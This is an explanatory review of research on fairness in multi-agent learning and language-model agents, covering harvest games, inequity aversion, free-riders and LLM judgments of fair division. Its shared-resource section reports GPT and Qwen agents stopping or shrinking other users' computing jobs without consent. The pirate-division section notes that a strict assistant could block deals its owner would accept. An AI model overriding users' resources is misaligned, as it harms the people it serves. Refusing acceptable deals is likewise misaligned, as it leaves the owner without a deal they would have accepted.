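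For about 900 games, the agents moved almost at random and plenty of apples survived. Then they became good at picking apples and stripped the field, and at the worst point they collected less than half as much as they had at the start. From about game 1,500, they learned to knock one another out. This left fewer agents picking at any moment, so the apples recovered and their total harvest rose slightly above its early level, although no agent had learned restraint.

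When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, it took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others. The others mostly ruined the rest of the field. Equality also fell on maps where walls made it easier to keep others out. The lasting commons that Ostrom studied had clear boundaries too, but those kept outsiders away from a resource the members shared.

### Envy and guilt

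Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learning agents a dislike of unequal payoffs, using the model by Fehr and Schmidt described earlier. For two agents with payoffs rᵢ and rⱼ, agent i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where α sets the penalty for having less (disadvantageous inequity, or envy) and β the penalty for having more (advantageous inequity, or guilt).

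Suppose Ada picks 6 apples and Ben picks 2. Ada's utility is 6 − 4β and Ben's is 2 − 4α. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which would give Ada a utility of 5.8 and Ben −18. If Ada gave Ben an apple, she would lose 1 but the gap would shrink by 2, so the reduction in guilt would outweigh her loss only if β were above 0.5.

In a long game, a much smaller β can be enough. Agents pick apples at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues replaced the payoffs in the two penalties with running totals that gradually fade. If the totals fade by 5% a step, one apple adds 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 over time. When Ada is already ahead and β is 0.05, her guilt about that apple eventually adds up to 0.05 × 20 = 1, as much as the apple is worth.

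Envy works through punishment. In these games, an agent could fine another, losing 1 itself and taking 50 from the target. If Ben fines Ada, he is left with 1 and she with −44. If he feels envy but no guilt, his utility rises from −18 to 1, although their combined payoff falls from 8 to −43.

Guilt and envy helped in different games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. Guilty agents learned to do this because cleaning produces apples for others and so reduces their own lead. Envious agents could fine free-riders, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents have to leave apples unpicked. Guilt worked poorly there because whether picking an apple does harm depends on how many other apples are nearby, which changes constantly. Envious agents could fine others just when they overharvested, and a single envious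 agent among five could sustain the apples.

Both remedies had drawbacks. The fines in Harvest destroyed a large part of what the group gained. Guilt in Cleanup worked only if most of the group felt it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. In the successful groups of five, two agents did most of the cleaning, so a dislike of unequal payoffs did not lead to an equal division of the work.

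A Gini index can hide an unequal division of work. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, a February 2026 study of fair objectives in Cleanup, the index covers the apples each agent eats, so an agent that cleaned all day and ate an equal share would count as fairly treated.

### Agents with different prospects

Comparing raw payoffs can also lead agents to the wrong choices if they start from unequal positions. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners, here called Ada and Ben. Suppose an earlier conviction adds five years to every sentence Ben can get.

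| | Years for Ada, Ben | Gap | Position in own range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only Ben defects | 3, 5 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Only Ada defects | 0, 8 | 8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | 2, 7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

If Ada cooperates, Ben can save a year by betraying her. This also narrows the gap between them from 5 years to 2, so an envious Ben has even more reason to betray her than a selfish one. A guilty Ada would feel she was still too well off.

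Demir and colleagues therefore rescale each agent's running total to its position between that agent's lowest and highest totals so far. They also hold agents with more influence to a higher standard, and replace global information about payoffs with local feedback. In games with unequal agents, cooperation emerged faster than with the older methods.

However, the rescaling treats Ben's extra five years as a given. It tests whether the two treat each other equally well within the sentences available to them. Someone who thinks the earlier conviction was unjust would want to put the raw gap back into the calculation.

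### Caring about others without seeing their rewards

Envy and guilt require each agent to know how well the others are doing. Programs in a simulation can read one another's rewards, but House B can't tell how much a warm evening is worth to House C. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces this information with a kind of empathy. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same predictor to what it observes another agent doing. In effect, it estimates what it would have earned in the other's place.

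The agents still have to see one another's observations and actions during training, but they exchange no messages, and after training each acts on its own observations. One version also estimates future earnings, because an agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing yet but will soon benefit.

In all three games tested, the best of these learners beat selfish learners on both total reward and Nash welfare, the product of the agents' rewards. In one version of Cleanup, the learners with inequity aversion produced more total reward than agents that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent got more than twice as much as the worst-off agent in the other group. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most total reward, but nearly all of the extra reward went to one agent.

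Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing, because some agent has to do the costly job. They gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated earnings over many games, which reduced the value of further gains to an agent already ahead. In a game where some agents must pull a lever at a cost so that others can escape, the agents then shared the job instead of leaving it to the same ones every time.

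The estimates are most reliable when all agents value the same things. If House C needs heat for a newborn and House B doesn't, B's predictor would underestimate how much C values heat.

### Fair agents and a single free-rider

Designers can also build fairness into a goal that the whole group maximises. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents learn from a weighted sum of everyone's gains, and an agent's weight falls as its expected reward rises. With α = 1, a gain to an agent expecting a reward of 6 counts roughly a third as much as the same gain to an agent expecting 2, and with α = 2 it counts a ninth as much.

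Agents can be slow to learn how to maximise Nash welfare without a central authority. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), agents share their estimates with one another, and their total shortfall after T rounds is guaranteed to grow no faster than T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it could take sixteen times as many rounds.

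A more serious problem is that fair agents give way to whoever has least, and a selfish agent can take what they leave. Savcı (2026) studied this in *Learning to Contest*, with six agents and one unit of a resource per step. Each agent claims the unit or yields. A lone claimant gets all of it. If several claim, a fraction c goes to waste and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the worst-off agent.

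When c = 1, contesting a free-rider's claim only destroys the unit. When c is lower, an agent can gain by resisting. With c = 0.5, a worst-off agent that contests the claim gets 0.25 instead of 0, and the free-rider gets 0.25 instead of 1. But agents that contested everything would waste half the resource even with no free-rider in the group, so they have to infer from one another's behaviour whether to resist.

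Savcı trained agents to do this against a growing set of free-riders, each trained to exploit an earlier version of the group. The table compares these agents with three earlier kinds of fair learner and with a central allocator. The last column shows how much a newly trained free-rider could take, as a multiple of its fair share.

| Method | Resource delivered with no free-rider | Free-rider's take |
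|---|---|---|
| Generalized Gini welfare | 100% | 6.0 |
| FEN | 68–98% | 3.0–6.0 |
| SOTO | 10–70% | 1.0 |
| Savcı's method | 98% | 1.2–1.5 |
| Central allocation by need | 100% | 1.0 |

A take of 6 means the free-rider got everything. Under Savcı's method, the free-rider got 20% to 25% of the total, compared with a fair share of about 17%. The older learners still did poorly when they were trained against free-riders in the same way.

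The defence weakens against a free-rider that keeps claiming regardless of the consequences, especially when contested units are mostly wasted, and it transfers poorly to groups of 12 or 24 in those conditions. The agents also need a public record of what everyone has received and how often they have claimed. When nobody claims, the rules of the game allocate by need, so the method partly relies on a central allocator.

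### What language models call fair

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked seven language models questions that 150 people had already answered. In each question, the respondent is one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the respondent, who gets a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together. That is 31% of the total, which passes the 1/n test from earlier.

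Some divisions were envy-free, some were proportional, and others met only weaker standards, such as giving the respondent a share that would be proportional with one more item. Depending on the version, respondents saw only their own items or everybody's, and said whether their share was acceptable or whether they would rather swap. The table shows how often they accepted the share or kept it.

| | Own items shown | All items shown | Asked if acceptable | Asked whether to swap |
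|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% | 58% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

Models and people ranked the fairness standards similarly, with envy-freeness at the top. But most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did, and accepted divisions that met only weaker standards less often. Stronger reasoning did not bring the models' answers closer to people's. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, matched individual human answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the small Phi-4.

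When respondents could see how others valued the items, people took swaps that helped both sides in fewer than half of the cases where one was available, while all the models did so in over 80%. Despite their strictness, most models never chose swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, though a substantial fraction of people did. Three models were significantly more likely than people to choose swaps that benefited only themselves.

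The wording of the question affected which standard a model applied. Han and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning of three models. When a model was shown only its own items, its reasoning was mostly about whether they made up a quarter of the total value. When it had to decide whether to swap, its reasoning was mostly about its own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Building a negotiating assistant around offers to swap may therefore make it less fair-minded than asking it to assess shares.

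Han and colleagues also tried training two models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptable shares, but it did so by repeating the most common answer whether or not the division was fair. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap questions fell by over 40%. Han and colleagues attribute these results to the small amount of data and don't rule out that such training could work.

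They also warn against assuming that a strict model is safe. When items can't be split, as with the shared car charger, there is often no envy-free division, and an assistant that insists on one could block a deal its owner would have accepted. The human answers came mainly from the US and Canada. None of the questions involved need or merit, so the study can't show how models would weigh House C's need against House A's contribution.

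### What language models contribute

A language model's stated preferences are a poor guide to how it plays games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used 15 standard tests to estimate models' concern for themselves, others, equality and the environment. The estimates did not consistently predict what the models did in a public goods game, a shared-resource game and a game of collective risk. Estimates based on play in one game did help predict play in the others.

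Language models can even identify the choice with the higher payoff and still not make it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the 120-unit target is 20 units per player.

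Reaching the target leaves the players with 20 each on average. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half. At p = 0.1, contributing nothing would leave each player with 36 on average.

Four of the five models tested contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk, and four also contributed when there was no risk. When asked separately which strategy earned more, several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount. At low risk, the resulting payoffs are equal, with a Gini index of 0, but the players get little more than half of what they could have had.

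Equal contributions are also fragile in mixed groups. Whoever gives less than the rest of the group always earns more on average, because everyone faces the same risk of catastrophe. If six players each plan to give exactly 20 and one skips the last round, the pool reaches 118 instead of 120 and all six are exposed to that risk.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested whether a good example would increase contributions. They ran 108 sessions of a public goods game with ten agents each, using GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In each of ten rounds, agents gave a fraction of their wealth to a pool, which was tripled and split equally among all ten. Each unit given therefore returned only 0.3 units to the giver. In some sessions, one or two of the ten agents were scripts that always gave everything. The other agents saw either each agent's contribution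 or only the average.

With no scripted givers and contributions kept private, giving started at around 55% and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one scripted giver almost stopped the decline, and adding two turned it into a slight rise. Making contributions public helped about as much as adding one scripted giver.

The researchers also asked the agents what they expected others to give. With two scripted givers in the group, agents underestimated how much the others would give and gave less relative to their own expectations. In a final one-off round with "9 new strangers", agents from groups with scripted givers were no more generous overall than the rest. GPT-4.1 gave very little in that round unless it had played in public with two scripted givers.

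Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm of cooperation. The final round is only weak evidence for this. Agents entered it with just a summary of their beliefs, and the experiment could not change the underlying models, so a norm had little means of persisting. Part of the agents' apparent pessimism could also come from averaging. If seven of an agent's nine partners give 50% and the two scripts give 100%, the average is 61%, so an agent that expects 50% is right about everyone except the scripts.

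The study measured how much agents gave, but the resulting division of payoffs looks less attractive. Suppose that in the first round the two scripted agents give all 10 of their tokens and the other eight agents give 5 each. The pool of 60 tokens triples to 180, and each agent receives 18. The scripted agents, whose example sustains cooperation, end with 18 tokens, while the others end with 23.

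Making contributions visible doesn't always help, either. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let ten copies of a small model see varying numbers of one another's past actions. In a public goods game, the group did best when agents saw none of them. Agents tended to copy what they saw, which helped in games where they needed to agree but did harm where the common behaviour was free-riding. Ilami and Heydari tested only one model, so their result may differ from Hu and colleagues' because of the model as much as the game.

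### One agent for everybody, or one each?

In these games, every agent plays for itself, but a real assistant usually acts for a person, and that person's neighbours may have assistants too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Either one coordinator agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

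The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result. For the clinic, this is the share of cases in which an urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | Model | One coordinator | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
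| Merge queue | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

When one user in a group order or booking made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents failed for different reasons. In the computing scenarios, many did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. Ordering agents often placed the order before reading their messages. The special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases.

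GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5 never did. Sessions where this happened usually scored higher, because the score counted the value of finished work regardless of whose it was. Opus 5 also spread results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models, as measured by Jain's index.

Agents with a common rule often did as well as those with a central allocator, so these results favour central allocation less than they seem to. In the clinic, Opus 5's separate agents improved from 71% to 95%, well above its coordinator, when they were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on relevant information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one. For the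 computing budget, the remedy was an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others, which is closer to the head in Pitt and colleagues' simulations. When told to rank jobs by value, this agent beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

Identical agents may fail because they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. With the model Sol, they completed 6 on average. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The different numbers let agents with the same information act differently. They had no effect on Haiku, which made the same choice every time.

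### Paying agents for what they add

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had language models negotiate how to divide a joint reward using the Shapley value, which is the amount an agent adds to the group's payoff, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. In the paper's simplest game, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Together they gain 9 and neither can escape alone, so each should end with 4.5. The agent at the door therefore gives the other 5.5.

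Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others and asks for or offers a payment accordingly. Afterwards, the agents estimate their contributions from what happened and negotiate the final amounts. Hua and colleagues report better cooperation and fairer credit in the lever game, a team battle game and a simulated software company.

The paper's payoff table and its formula for the final stage both seem to contain errors. The table gives an agent −1 whether it pulls the lever or joins the other at the door, so it is no worse off pulling and the dilemma disappears. The text correctly gives both agents 0 if neither acts. The final-stage formula uses an agent's contribution to the full group in place of its contribution to each smaller group. In the lever game, each agent adds 9 to the full group, so the two would claim a total of 18 when there is only 9 to share.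 Negotiation might correct this, but an agent that trusted its calculation would have reason to reject an equal split of 4.5.

Even with the right formula, the agents would have to estimate what smaller groups could have earned, as Ada and Cleo must, and each could slant its estimate in its own favour.

Other researchers use the same idea to train agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes splitting a system's score among its agents by Shapley value, so that an agent that made the result worse gets a negative amount. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines rewards for group accuracy and good tool use with a Shapley-based credit for each agent. Its trained systems outperformed single agents by 23.66% on average and other multi-agent methods by 14.05%.

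The reward in this training is only a signal that adjusts an agent's future behaviour. An agent that gets too little credit may stop doing something useful, but it hasn't lost any money or electricity. Shapley credit can therefore make a team of programs work better without settling how their owners should divide what the team earns.
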